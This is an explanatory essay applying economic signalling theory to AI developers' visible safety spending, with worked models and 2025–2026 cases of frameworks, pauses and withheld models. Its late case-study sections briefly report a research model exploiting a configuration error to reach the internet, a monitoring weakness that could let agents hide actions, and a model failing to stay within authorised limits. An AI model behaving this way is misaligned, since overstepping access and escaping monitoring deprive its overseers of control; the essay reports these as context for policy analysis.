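# Safety spending as a signal among AI developers, and who would prefer a uniform safety floor

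## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains large, frontier general-purpose models, can ask an outside organisation to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The test takes staff time, computing power and possibly a fee, and it may delay the release. If no rule requires rival developers to do the same, they can skip the test, save the money and release sooner. METR, a research organisation, evaluates AI models both with and without their developers' involvement. Its *Featured Research* page lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, and 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement.

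The choice raises two questions. The first is whether developers pay for such tests partly to look safer than their rivals to customers, regulators and potential hires. The second is whether the developers that spend most readily on safety would prefer a single minimum standard for everyone. Both questions apply to all visible safety spending, which means any money, computing power or staff time that a developer devotes to safety, or any delay it accepts for safety, that outsiders can observe. Holding back a finished model counts if the public hears of it.

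### Four reasons to pay for a test

The test may simply make the model a better product. A firm that builds a legal or medical service on somebody else's model bears the cost when that model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) starts from the premise that a safer model saves such firms money, so the provider can charge them more for access.

A developer may also spend on safety to avoid accidents and their consequences. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual consequences of releasing an unsafe product. Buyers turn away or pay less, the company's reputation suffers, injured parties sue, and regulators may step in. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to consider these consequences before release.

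Some dangers extend beyond the company that creates them and its customers. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and a serious AI accident at one developer could harm every other developer, either directly or by leading legislators to impose rules on the whole industry. A test that reduces this shared risk also benefits rivals who did not pay for it, so each developer has a reason to leave the expense to others. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, find it implausible that profit alone drives AI companies, because the people who run and staff them care about the effects of their products. They mostly assume a pure profit motive anyway, as a worst case.

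The last reason is that the test can help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one. Most buyers of an AI system cannot judge its safety themselves, so without such help they have no basis for paying a careful developer more. A developer that submits to a test that a careless rival would avoid gives buyers some evidence that it is careful.

A single test can serve all four purposes, and an outsider sees the same expense whichever purpose mattered most. The wish to look safe accounts only for the part of the spending that would disappear if outsiders could never learn of it.

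### Private information, talk and signals

Economists call information private when one party has it and another party, who has a decision to make, does not. The party with the information is the sender and the party with the decision is the receiver. Here the developer is the sender, and the receiver may be a customer choosing a supplier, a regulator deciding whom to inspect or an engineer weighing a job offer. The developer knows more than any of them about its model, what it would cost to make a model safe and how much it cares about doing so. A leader is a developer for which safety costs less or matters more, and a laggard is one for which it costs more or matters less. Neither term refers to capability, so the company with the most powerful model could be a laggard.

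The developer could just tell people that it is careful. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk when it costs the same whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with an invented job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she is able but be miserable in it if she is not, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able regardless, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Between these extremes, someone who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey rough information.

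A developer's general assurance that it takes safety seriously looks like the case in which Sally wants the better-paid job regardless, because leaders and laggards both want customers to believe it. A narrower statement can be more credible. A developer that tells a hospital its model is unsuitable for dosing drugs may well be telling the truth, because a bad match would hurt both of them. A statement also stops being cheap talk when lying carries its own penalty, for instance where the law punishes false claims.

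Where talk fails, the sender can use a costly signal: an observable action that a leader can afford and a laggard would not find worth copying. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the idea for education. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but applicants can acquire schooling. This takes money, time and effort, and Spence's critical assumption is that these costs are lower for able applicants. If employers offer higher wages to people with enough schooling, able applicants find it worth acquiring and less able ones do not. The employers then find that their educated recruits are more productive, and keep offering the higher wage. The schooling in this example teaches nothing useful on the job, and is informative only because its costs to less able applicants outweigh what they would gain from it.

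An expensive outside test can help an onlooker tell leaders from laggards only if the cost or the stakes differ between them. If every developer faced the same cost and stood to gain the same from looking safe, all of them would make the same choice, and the onlooker would learn nothing from it. The amount spent must also be high enough to deter a laggard but low enough to be worthwhile for a leader, and a small numerical model can show where that range lies. Spence notes that when a signal is available only in large increments, there may be no option within the range.

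He also uses the word "signal" only for things the sender can change, and calls attributes the sender cannot change "indices". A developer's decision to commission a test next month is a signal, and its record of past accidents is an index.

Two outcomes are possible once everyone has adjusted to everyone else. In a separating outcome, leaders commission the test and laggards do not, so observers can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, all developers act alike, so observers learn nothing about which is which. Either nobody commissions a test, or everybody does because any developer that stopped would look suspicious. Spence describes job requirements like the latter case, which every applicant meets at some expense and from which the employer learns nothing.

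The parallel with education is imperfect because Spence's model assumes that schooling doesn't make workers more productive, whereas a safety test can find faults. Universal testing might therefore make models safer even though it wouldn't distinguish one company from another. If a test were useful enough to pay for itself at every company, all of them would buy it, so it would no longer distinguish the leaders.

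Reputation is a bigger difference. Spence assumes that job applicants have no reputation for honesty to protect, because they are numerous and each enters the market only now and then. He warns that other markets, such as those for consumer durables, are likely to work quite differently. AI developers are few, and they release models repeatedly. If a developer makes false claims this year, the same customers might disbelieve it next year, and that risk can make a plain statement more credible. But Spence's employer learns the truth about a recruit some time after hiring. A customer soon notices a model's everyday faults but could use it for years without learning how well its developer guards against a rare catastrophe, so mistaken beliefs about that protection could last a long time.

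*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI companies and adds that governments and campaigning organisations also send signals. A public call for transparency changes what customers look for, and therefore how they interpret a developer's next publication.

### What a frontier safety framework is

Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a document in which the company says how it will look for severe risks in its most advanced models and what it will do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as plans to evaluate, monitor and control models before and during deployment. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

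A typical framework sets thresholds. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it or comes close. The version of OpenAI's framework in force in December 2025 set one such threshold at a model that could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. The safeguards may be restrictions on what users can do with the model, or stronger protection of its weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also mentions thresholds at which a developer may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards.

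Frameworks differ on this point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on deployment, nine stated conditions for calling off a deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The first frameworks, from September 2023 onwards, were voluntary. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

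A large company can write a safety framework at little expense, but following it can be very expensive, because a developer that stops when its own halting condition is met gives up revenue and possibly its market position. The document may therefore be close to cheap talk, while the evaluations, security work and delays behind it are costly signals. An observer has to look beyond the text to tell which of the two a developer is offering.

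### A floor, an exact standard and a transfer

A uniform safety floor is a minimum that every developer must meet and may exceed. If *s* is what a developer spends on safety and *f* is the floor, the rule is *s* ≥ *f*. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) represents regulation as a minimum on the safety investment of companies that build a general technology and of those that adapt it to particular uses. The cost of meeting a uniform floor can still vary between developers, and a leader might welcome the floor because of the burden it places on rivals.

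An exact common standard is a level that all developers meet and none visibly exceeds, so that *s* = *f* as far as any outsider can tell. It could arise if all developers sent their models to the same laboratory for the same test, and the laboratory published only that they had passed. A developer might still do more in private, but it would get no credit for it.

People who speak of "a common standard" often don't say whether they mean a floor or an exact level. If a law requires one outside test before every release, a leader that wants to stand out can still commission two tests, or a longer one, or let the testers publish whatever they find. Developers would go on competing to look safest from a higher starting point, whereas an exact standard would prevent this. Anyone who argues that a rule would free leaders from competitive display therefore needs to assume an exact standard, or give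 some reason to believe that nobody would bother to go above the floor. A floor may still be worth having for other reasons, mainly because it raises spending by developers that would otherwise fall below it. If every developer already spends more than the floor, none of them has to do anything new.

A transfer of resources moves money, computing power or a share of future profits from one developer to another without restricting how the recipient uses them, so both developers still choose their own safety spending. It can still affect safety, because a developer with more computing power, or with a stake in its rival's success, may choose a different balance between care and speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines a related policy, subsidies to developers, and how cheaper computing power would alter the safety they choose. Unlike a transfer between developers, which makes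 one of them poorer, a state subsidy brings in resources from outside the industry.

### Too much for show, or too little because of a race

Two accounts of competition have opposite implications for safety spending. On the signalling account, developers may spend more on visible safety than they would like, because each leader has to spend enough to deter imitators. The extra spending improves a leader's reputation but doesn't necessarily improve safety. Spence raised the same possibility for education, where people can rationally get more schooling than is needed to sort applicants.

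The racing account starts from the advantage of being first. A developer that spends time and computing power on safety has less of both for speed, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) centre their model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* on this trade-off. Askell and colleagues argue that such competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety even when many of them would prefer less risk. Each would take more care if it could count on the others to do the same, but a company that takes more care than its rivals falls behind.

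Both accounts could hold at the same company. A developer might spend heavily on tests that make the news and neglect security work that outsiders will never hear about. Both accounts also measure "too much" and "too little" against what the developers would choose if they could all agree, and the public might want more safety than that. The accounts differ on the remedy. Developers tired of spending for show would want a limit on visible spending, which only an exact common standard provides, while a floor can give developers caught in a race the guarantee they would want that their rivals will not cut corners.

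Someone who has to judge between the accounts can begin with a market in which there is no race, and ask whether leaders could afford a level of visible spending that laggards would decline to match. If they could not, the spending cannot set anyone apart, and something else must explain it. If they could, the next questions are whether the costs of a particular measure, such as the outside test, fit that pattern, and whether any customer, regulator or recruit rewards it. The analysis can then add a floor and work out separately what leaders and laggards would gain and lose. The race comes after that, since it may change who wants the floor, and with it comes the question of whether a transfer would work better. What developers say in favour of regulation is best left until late, because a leader that wants relief from the race and a leader that hopes to burden its rivals could sign the same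 statement, and a laggard could add its name with little sacrifice.

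## Working out when visible safety spending sets a developer apart

A small model with two kinds of developer shows how much visible safety a leader has to buy to stand out. The model follows Spence's example of workers and schooling. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and aren't estimates for real companies.

Customers in the model cannot tell leaders from laggards directly, but they can see how many units of visible safety a developer buys. A developer earns 6 more if customers believe it is a leader rather than a laggard. Each unit, such as a week of outside testing, costs a leader 1 and a laggard 2, perhaps because the laggard has more faults to explain and repair. In the first version of the model, the units affect only what customers believe.

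### The range in which a signal works

Suppose customers treat any developer that buys at least three units as a leader, and any other as a laggard. A laggard that bought three units would pay 6 to gain 6, so it has no reason to buy them. A leader pays 3 to gain 6 and comes out 3 ahead. Leaders therefore buy three units, laggards buy none, and the customers' rule turns out to be correct. If customers required only two units, laggards would buy them too, since they would pay 4 to gain 6, and the rule would soon prove wrong. If customers required seven, even a leader would pay more than it gained.

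A threshold of *s* units deters laggards if 6 − 2*s* ≤ 0, and leaders will meet it if 6 − *s* ≥ 0. Any threshold from three to six units therefore separates the two. Spence found a similar range for schooling. A leader keeps 3 when the threshold is three units but only 1 when it is five, while a laggard still earns nothing extra and customers learn no more. The threshold could still settle at five if customers expect five and assume that any developer who buys less is a laggard.

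If developers could buy only two-week or seven-week tests, neither length would fall inside the range, because laggards would run the two-week test too and leaders would refuse the seven-week one.

### What developers earn if nobody signals

Suppose that no developer spends anything on visible safety, and that customers don't hold this against anyone and pay every developer according to the average. If a share *p* of developers are leaders, each developer earns 6*p*. A leader that has to prove itself keeps 3 at best, so it does better without signalling when 6*p* is more than 3, or *p* is more than one half. For example, each developer earns 4.8 without signalling if eight in ten are leaders, but only 1.2 if two in ten are, in which case a leader would much rather pay to stand out.

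Laggards prefer no signalling whatever the share of leaders, because they then earn something instead of nothing. Developers as a group also earn more without signalling. With two leaders among ten developers, signalling means the leaders together earn 3.6 more and the laggards together earn 9.6 less.

Spence showed that the abler group can gain from signalling only if the less able group's share of the population exceeds the ratio of the abler group's signalling cost to the less able group's. Here that ratio is one half. If a unit cost a laggard 4 instead of 2, a leader could stand out with one and a half units and keep 4.5. It would then prefer signalling as long as leaders made up less than three-quarters of the industry.

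This comparison assumes that customers lose nothing by not knowing which developer is which. A hospital that cannot identify a safe model may decline to use any model for serious work. Developers in an unsorted market would then earn less than 6*p*, and leaders would have more reason to signal.

### Why the quiet outcome is hard to sustain

Even when most developers are leaders, each leader can gain by buying the signal. In the industry with eight leaders in ten, everyone earns 4.8 when no one buys it. A developer that buys a single unit earns 6 if customers conclude that it is a leader. After paying for the unit, a leader would keep 5, which is more than 4.8, but a laggard would keep at most 4. Customers who consider who could gain from the purchase should therefore conclude that the buyer is a leader.

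This reasoning is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). When observers see an unexpected action, they should rule out any type of sender that would lose by taking it even with the most favourable response. An outcome fails the criterion if some sender could gain by changing its behaviour once observers reason this way.

With two types, the outcome in which nobody signals always fails, because some purchase between 3(1 − *p*) and 6(1 − *p*) units would benefit a leader but not a laggard. An outcome in which everybody buys the same positive amount fails for a similar reason. A separating threshold above three units also fails, because a laggard would lose by buying three and a half units even if everyone then took it for a leader, so a leader can safely cut back to that level. Only the cheapest separating outcome passes. According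 to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), Spence's analysis was not explicitly game-theoretic, and Cho and Kreps reached this result in the first complete game-theoretic treatment of his model.

One unit is enough to set the first leader apart, but only at first. Once leaders buy a unit, customers infer that developers without one are laggards. A laggard that buys nothing then earns nothing instead of 4.8, so it has reason to pay 2 for a unit and gain 6. Leaders have to buy more to deter imitation, until they reach three units and keep 3 each. Breaking away was profitable for each leader while the others stayed put, but all the leaders end up 1.8 worse off than when nobody signalled.

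The criterion is a proposal about which beliefs are reasonable, and game theorists dispute it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that the argument can fail with three or more types. To set itself apart from a laggard, a middling developer must choose a purchase that the laggard would refuse even for the reward of the best developer. But it can count only on a middling reward, which may not cover the expense. A stricter rule about beliefs restores the result for any number of types. Wolitzky also describes an objection known as the Stiglitz critique. The criterion relies on an imagined speech in which the sender explains why its action makes sense only for a good type. Critics reply that if senders can make such speeches, the model should include them and what receivers infer from them.

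### Lower costs or greater benefits

In the model so far, both kinds of developer value a good reputation equally, and the signal sets them apart because it costs them different amounts. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) also describes signals that cost every sender the same but benefit some more than others. Suppose each unit of the signal costs every developer 2, and a good reputation is worth 12 to one developer and 6 to another. The developer with less to gain stops at three units and the other would go as high as six, so the range that sets them apart is the same as before.

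Customers can infer from this kind of spending that a developer has a lot to gain from their trust, perhaps because it sells to banks and hospitals. The spending is evidence of safety only if developers with such customers also build safer models. A careless company with a large healthcare business could outspend a careful one that sells to game studios.

The lower-cost explanation fits AI safety better. A developer with good safety engineering has less to repair when outside testers arrive. Caring about safety can also lower the effective cost, provided the spending prevents some harm. If a unit of spending costs every developer 2, and a conscientious developer values the harm it prevents at 1, that developer's net cost is 1. But a given sum is also less of a burden to a rich company than to a poor one, so an expensive test might only separate rich developers from poor ones. Spence notes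 that a signal's cost can fall with one kind of ability and not with another. A safety signal works only if its cost falls with the quality that customers care about.

Technology can eliminate the difference in costs. Wojtowicz and DeDeo focus mainly on language models that make thoughtful apologies and essays easy to produce. They argue that a signal collapses if technology makes it as easy for the sender who used to find it harder as for the other sender, but keeps some of its power if the effort merely halves for both. If software let a laggard get through outside testing for 1 a unit, no threshold could deter the laggard without also deterring leaders.

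### How much of the reward the signal uses up

A leader at the cheapest threshold spends 3 to secure a reward of 6, so its waste ratio is one half. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, define this ratio as the cost of signalling divided by what the sender would gain if it could prove its type for free. In the two-type model, neither a harder test nor a smaller reward for passing it reduces the ratio.

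| Case | Units a leader must buy | Leader's bill | Leader's reward | Waste ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Every unit costs everyone twice as much | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| A good reputation is worth half as much | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| A unit costs a laggard 4 and a leader still 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1/4 |

If each unit of visible safety work costs every developer twice as much, laggards stop imitating leaders after half as many units. Leaders then need only half as many to set themselves apart, so they spend the same total. Halving the value of a good reputation halves both a leader's spending and its reward. A leader's spending falls relative to its reward only when the signal becomes more expensive for laggards relative to leaders.

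Frankel and Kartik prove a similar result for a continuous range of types. Let θ be a sender's type, which here would be how safe a developer is. Sending a signal of size *a* costs the sender *D*(*a*)θ^(−σ), and a reputation for being type θ is worth *s*θ^β, where *s* now stands for the stakes. The function *D* describes how difficult the signal is. The exponent σ describes how quickly costs fall as the type improves: if σ is 1, a developer twice as safe pays half as much for the same signal. The exponent β describes how steeply rewards rise. If β is 1, a reputation for being twice as safe brings twice the reward, and if β is 2 it brings four times as much. The waste ratio is then

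W = β / (β + σ).

With both exponents equal to 1, signalling uses up half the reward. The share rises to two-thirds if β is 2, and falls to a quarter if β is 1 and σ is 3. It doesn't depend on the difficulty or the stakes. Signals differ only in what they cost, so if a test gets harder, senders do less of it for the same money. Changing the stakes alone doesn't affect the share either, because it is the same as multiplying stakes and costs by the same number, which only changes the currency, and then returning the costs to their original level, which only changes the difficulty.

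Difficulty and stakes drop out only if costs are multiplicative, meaning that a harder test raises everyone's costs by the same proportion. The simple formula also requires the two exponents to be constant, which economists call an isoelastic environment. The ratio compares a separating outcome with an unattainable world in which proof is free.

The result no longer holds if testing carries a fixed fee. Suppose every developer pays 1 before the first unit. A laggard now gives up at 2.5 units, and a leader pays 3.5, or 58 per cent of its reward. If the stakes double to 12, the leader pays 6.5, or 54 per cent. Frankel and Kartik confirm that without multiplicative costs the ratio can move either way as the stakes change. Outside testers may well charge such fees, so for AI developers the formula is a benchmark rather than a forecast.

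Competition for a limited number of prizes increases waste. If *N* senders compete for one prize, their types are spread evenly and σ is 1, the waste ratio is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 50 per cent with two senders and 80 per cent with five. Adding prizes lowers the ratio. A government would therefore cause more wasteful signalling, relative to the reward, if it gave one large contract to whichever developer looked safest than if it divided the work among several.

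The expense may still be worthwhile if somebody can use the information. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they believe to be abler, and find that separation is better than pooling when workers differ enough in ability or when signalling costs fall steeply enough as ability rises. If β and σ are both 2, for example, the standard deviation of ability has to exceed its average. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014) studies a version in which signalling helps to put people in suitable jobs. The share of abler people determines whether the result is efficient signalling, inefficient signalling or pooling. The equivalent for AI would be customers who reserve their most dangerous work for the safest developer's model.

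### When the spending itself reduces harm

A safety test that finds a real fault can also reduce accident costs. Suppose each unit saves the developer 0.5 in this way. The net cost per unit falls to 0.5 for a leader and 1.5 for a laggard, and laggards now give up at four units instead of three. A leader buys four units at a net cost of 2 and keeps 4, so it is better off than before and buys more safety. If each unit saved the developer more than 2, even a laggard would profit from buying it, and the spending would no longer set anyone apart.

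Reducing harm to other people counts differently, because the developer doesn't keep the savings. Suppose each unit spares the public 1.5 in expected harm and saves the developer nothing. A leader still buys three units for 3, but the public gains 4.5. An industry made up mostly of leaders would earn more if nobody signalled, but the public would lose that protection. Spending that the industry would count as waste can therefore be well worth having. Frankel and Kartik leave such benefits out of their ratio, which they expect to serve as the cost side of a fuller calculation.

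Signalling may not direct safety spending to where it would do the most good, though. In a separating outcome, laggards spend nothing on visible safety, and their models may have the most faults left to find. This is one reason to consider a uniform safety floor.

### When the strongest developers skip the signal

The model assumes that customers know nothing about a developer except what it spends. If they have other information, the best developers may forgo the visible safety spending that middling ones use as a signal. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling. It requires at least three types of developer, and the customers' other information must be imperfect, so that a developer cannot be sure what they have heard.

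Their example is a job interview. Low, medium and high applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and there are as many low applicants as high ones. Medium and high applicants have good grades, while a low applicant would have to lie about hers, at a cost of at least 300. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends all the high applicants, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones. Suppose the interviewer assumes that anyone who mentions good grades is medium. A medium applicant gets 700 if she mentions her grades. If she keeps quiet, she gets either 900 or 400, depending on the boss, for an average of 650, so she mentions them. A high applicant would also get 700 by mentioning her grades, but she gets 900 by keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet, as the low applicants do. The applicants make the same choices even if the boss misjudges a quarter of the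 high and low applicants, because a high applicant who keeps quiet then expects 712.5, which is still more than 700.

An AI developer could be in the high applicant's position if customers had good evidence of its safety from another source, such as a public record of incidents. It might then skip a basic certificate that middling rivals need to avoid being mistaken for the least safe developers. Anyone who judged developers by their certificates alone would be unable to tell the safest from the least safe, because neither would have one.

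High types may countersignal even when the signal is useful in itself. In the interview example, high applicants would still forgo good grades that were worth up to 200 to them for other reasons, so the strongest developer might skip a test that would have found faults. Raising the signal's cost can have the opposite of the intended effect, because if it becomes too expensive for medium types, they stop sending it and high types have to start sending it to stand out from them. An upper limit on the signal makes countersignalling more likely, because high types can't simply outdo medium ones. A pass-or-fail test has such a limit. When Feltovich and colleagues tried two versions of the game in a laboratory in 1995, play began almost identically, but many high types learned to countersignal in the version with extra information and almost none did in the version without it.

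Extra information also makes it easier to sustain an outcome in which nobody signals, even with only two types of developer. In the earlier industry with eight leaders in ten, customers' other evidence might let a leader expect 5.4 without signalling and a laggard 2.4, instead of 4.8 each. A leader would then gain from signalling only if it could do so with fewer than 0.6 units, while a laggard might profit from copying any purchase below 1.8. Any purchase that would benefit a leader could therefore also benefit a laggard, so the outcome passes the intuitive criterion. When customers can learn more about developers from other sources, they can infer less from a developer's decision not to pay for a test.

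## Testing whether a safety measure is a signal

In the two-type model, everyone knows what a unit of visible safety costs each type of developer. Someone who reads about a real test, pause or promise has to work out those costs from incomplete evidence. Four checks help: whether outsiders can see the measure, whether it costs a less safe developer more, whether a developer could fake it or quietly reverse it, and whether the developer would have taken it even if nobody could see it.

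### What evidence answers each check

Outsiders often see only the announcement of a safety measure. If a developer promises a month of security work, customers cannot see the work until somebody reports on it. The most useful reports come from people whose words the developer cannot edit, such as former staff, regulators, or outside testers with the right to publish.

Finding out whether a measure costs a less safe developer more requires comparing how many faults each developer had to repair to pass the same test and how long the repairs took, and checking whether developers with poor records declined to take part. The total amount spent doesn't show this. If developers with very different practices all adopt a measure, it is probably cheap enough for all of them. This may now be true of publishing a safety framework, which a dozen companies have done.

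Sarita Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* discusses how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator can hardly fake its agility, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Rosenstock treats cost and unfakeability as two views of the same protection, because either can deter an impostor. A safety report is easy to fake if the developer picks the tests and can leave out bad results. Vague wording also helps an impostor, just as a seller can shrink a "bushel" more easily than a kilogram. An outsider can check who chose the tests and whether the developer keeps a dated public record of every change to its promises.

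The last check is the hardest because, as Rosenstock points out, nobody can detect an intention directly. Measures that a developer took before outsiders could have known about them provide indirect evidence. Outsiders can also look for a sufficient reason other than reputation, such as a recent incident, a security need or a danger threshold the developer had written down in advance. If one of these explains the measure, there is no need to assume the developer wanted to impress anyone, although that wish may still have affected the timing or the publicity.

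A measure can be informative even if the developer would have taken it with nobody watching. Customers who learn by accident that a company spent months repairing a model still learn something about it. The last check helps predict what developers would do if their work went unobserved.

The answers can also change over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A standard example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that encouraged people to breed them. If customers began to reward developers for commissioning more outside tests, developers could commission many easy ones, and the number of tests would gradually stop being a useful signal.

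### When the sender pays

The timing of the cost affects how easily a developer can escape it. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four mechanisms that can make a signal costly.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
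| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset the cost later | Investments in more interpretable models |

CSET calls a signal costly if its sender will lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down or failing to follow through. Spence also required the signal to be costlier for senders who have less of the quality it is meant to show. A testing laboratory costs about the same whoever builds it, so customers may be able to infer only that its owner is rich.

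Reducible costs come closer to Spence's condition. A developer that invests in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, recovers more of the money if it uses them to find faults than if it has no interest in doing so. Tying hands can work too, because a developer that intends to keep its word expects to lose little, but only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the developer. Installment costs require observers to keep watching, since a developer can stop paying at any time.

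CSET wrote mainly about governments, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently. It adds that not all signals are intentional.

### Claude, the GPT-4 system card and a promise of computing power

CSET applied its scheme to two decisions by AI companies. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET read this as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited, and concluded that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the precautions against them, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. CSET thought the card worked less well as a signal, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed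 it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

As a signal, the delay in releasing Claude was costly but not very visible. Customers who didn't know in 2022 that Claude existed could not reward Anthropic for withholding it. This makes a reputational motive less likely, although Anthropic could have expected to publicize the delay later. The delay is also little evidence of how Anthropic would act later, because that cost stopped accruing once it released Claude. Anthropic later released models it described as at the frontier, and critics complained that it had led investors and staff to expect otherwise.

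The system card was easy to see but also easy to imitate. An honest card should embarrass a developer more if its model has more faults. But the developer writes the card and can emphasise the tests its model did well on. Rosenstock notes that companies do this so routinely that people tend to regard it as normal business rather than deception. A card is better evidence if outside testers supply part of it and can publish their findings themselves.

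In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that was even harder for outsiders to check. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received what OpenAI had promised.

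This was an attempt at tying hands, but customers and recruits had no way to check compliance, so a breach could go unnoticed until somebody left the company and complained. The wording also left room for dispute, since it set a four-year total but no yearly minimum. A laggard that expected to break such a promise would have risked little by making it.

### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

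Holding back a finished model is more expensive than writing a document about it. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that a developer earns good margins on a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay therefore shortens the brief period the developer has to recover its costs.

A high cost isn't enough, though, and a pause can even cost a safer developer more than a less safe one. Suppose a pause costs any developer 5 in revenue. It prevents expected accident losses of 4 at a developer whose models are badly contained, but only 1 at a developer whose models are well contained. The net cost is then 1 for the developer with badly contained models and 4 for the other, so the first is more willing to pause. An outsider may therefore be right to take a pause as bad news about the model.

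In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said that unreleased models were showing varying degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. The pause may have meant that OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic or that its models were more worrying.

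OpenAI had written down the threshold beforehand, so the threshold explains the August pause without signalling. But the company also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, so outsiders could not assume that the same finding would lead to another pause. OpenAI's employees were also an audience for the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Toner, who was no longer on the board, considered the pause a positive sign.

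OpenAI's next pause was a response to an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. For three weeks, an outsider could have believed that the company was still bearing the cost of a pause that had ended.

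OpenAI's repairs were also hard to check. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes, so the evidence for the repairs came from the company itself.

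The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra can also be explained without appealing to reputation. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A business that lets a model act on its behalf would regard this as a defect, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if nobody ever heard of the decision.

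*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model too capable at cyberattacks for general release. It gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers' models caught up. That explains the restriction, but Anthropic could have restricted the model without also publishing a 244-page system card. The card may have served to warn defenders or to display care. Anthropic also gave up less by restricting the model than it would have by withholding it completely, because the partners could still use it. A developer without enough computing power to serve a large model to everyone would have given up even less, for reasons unrelated to safety.

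Claude Fable 5 is a contrasting case. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve" the model. If a developer needs the government's approval to release a model, the model's absence from the market is not evidence of how careful the developer would be without that requirement.

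Signalling is hardest to rule out for the pause Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run from November to January. It would spend the extra six weeks on staffing and technical changes, including computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones.

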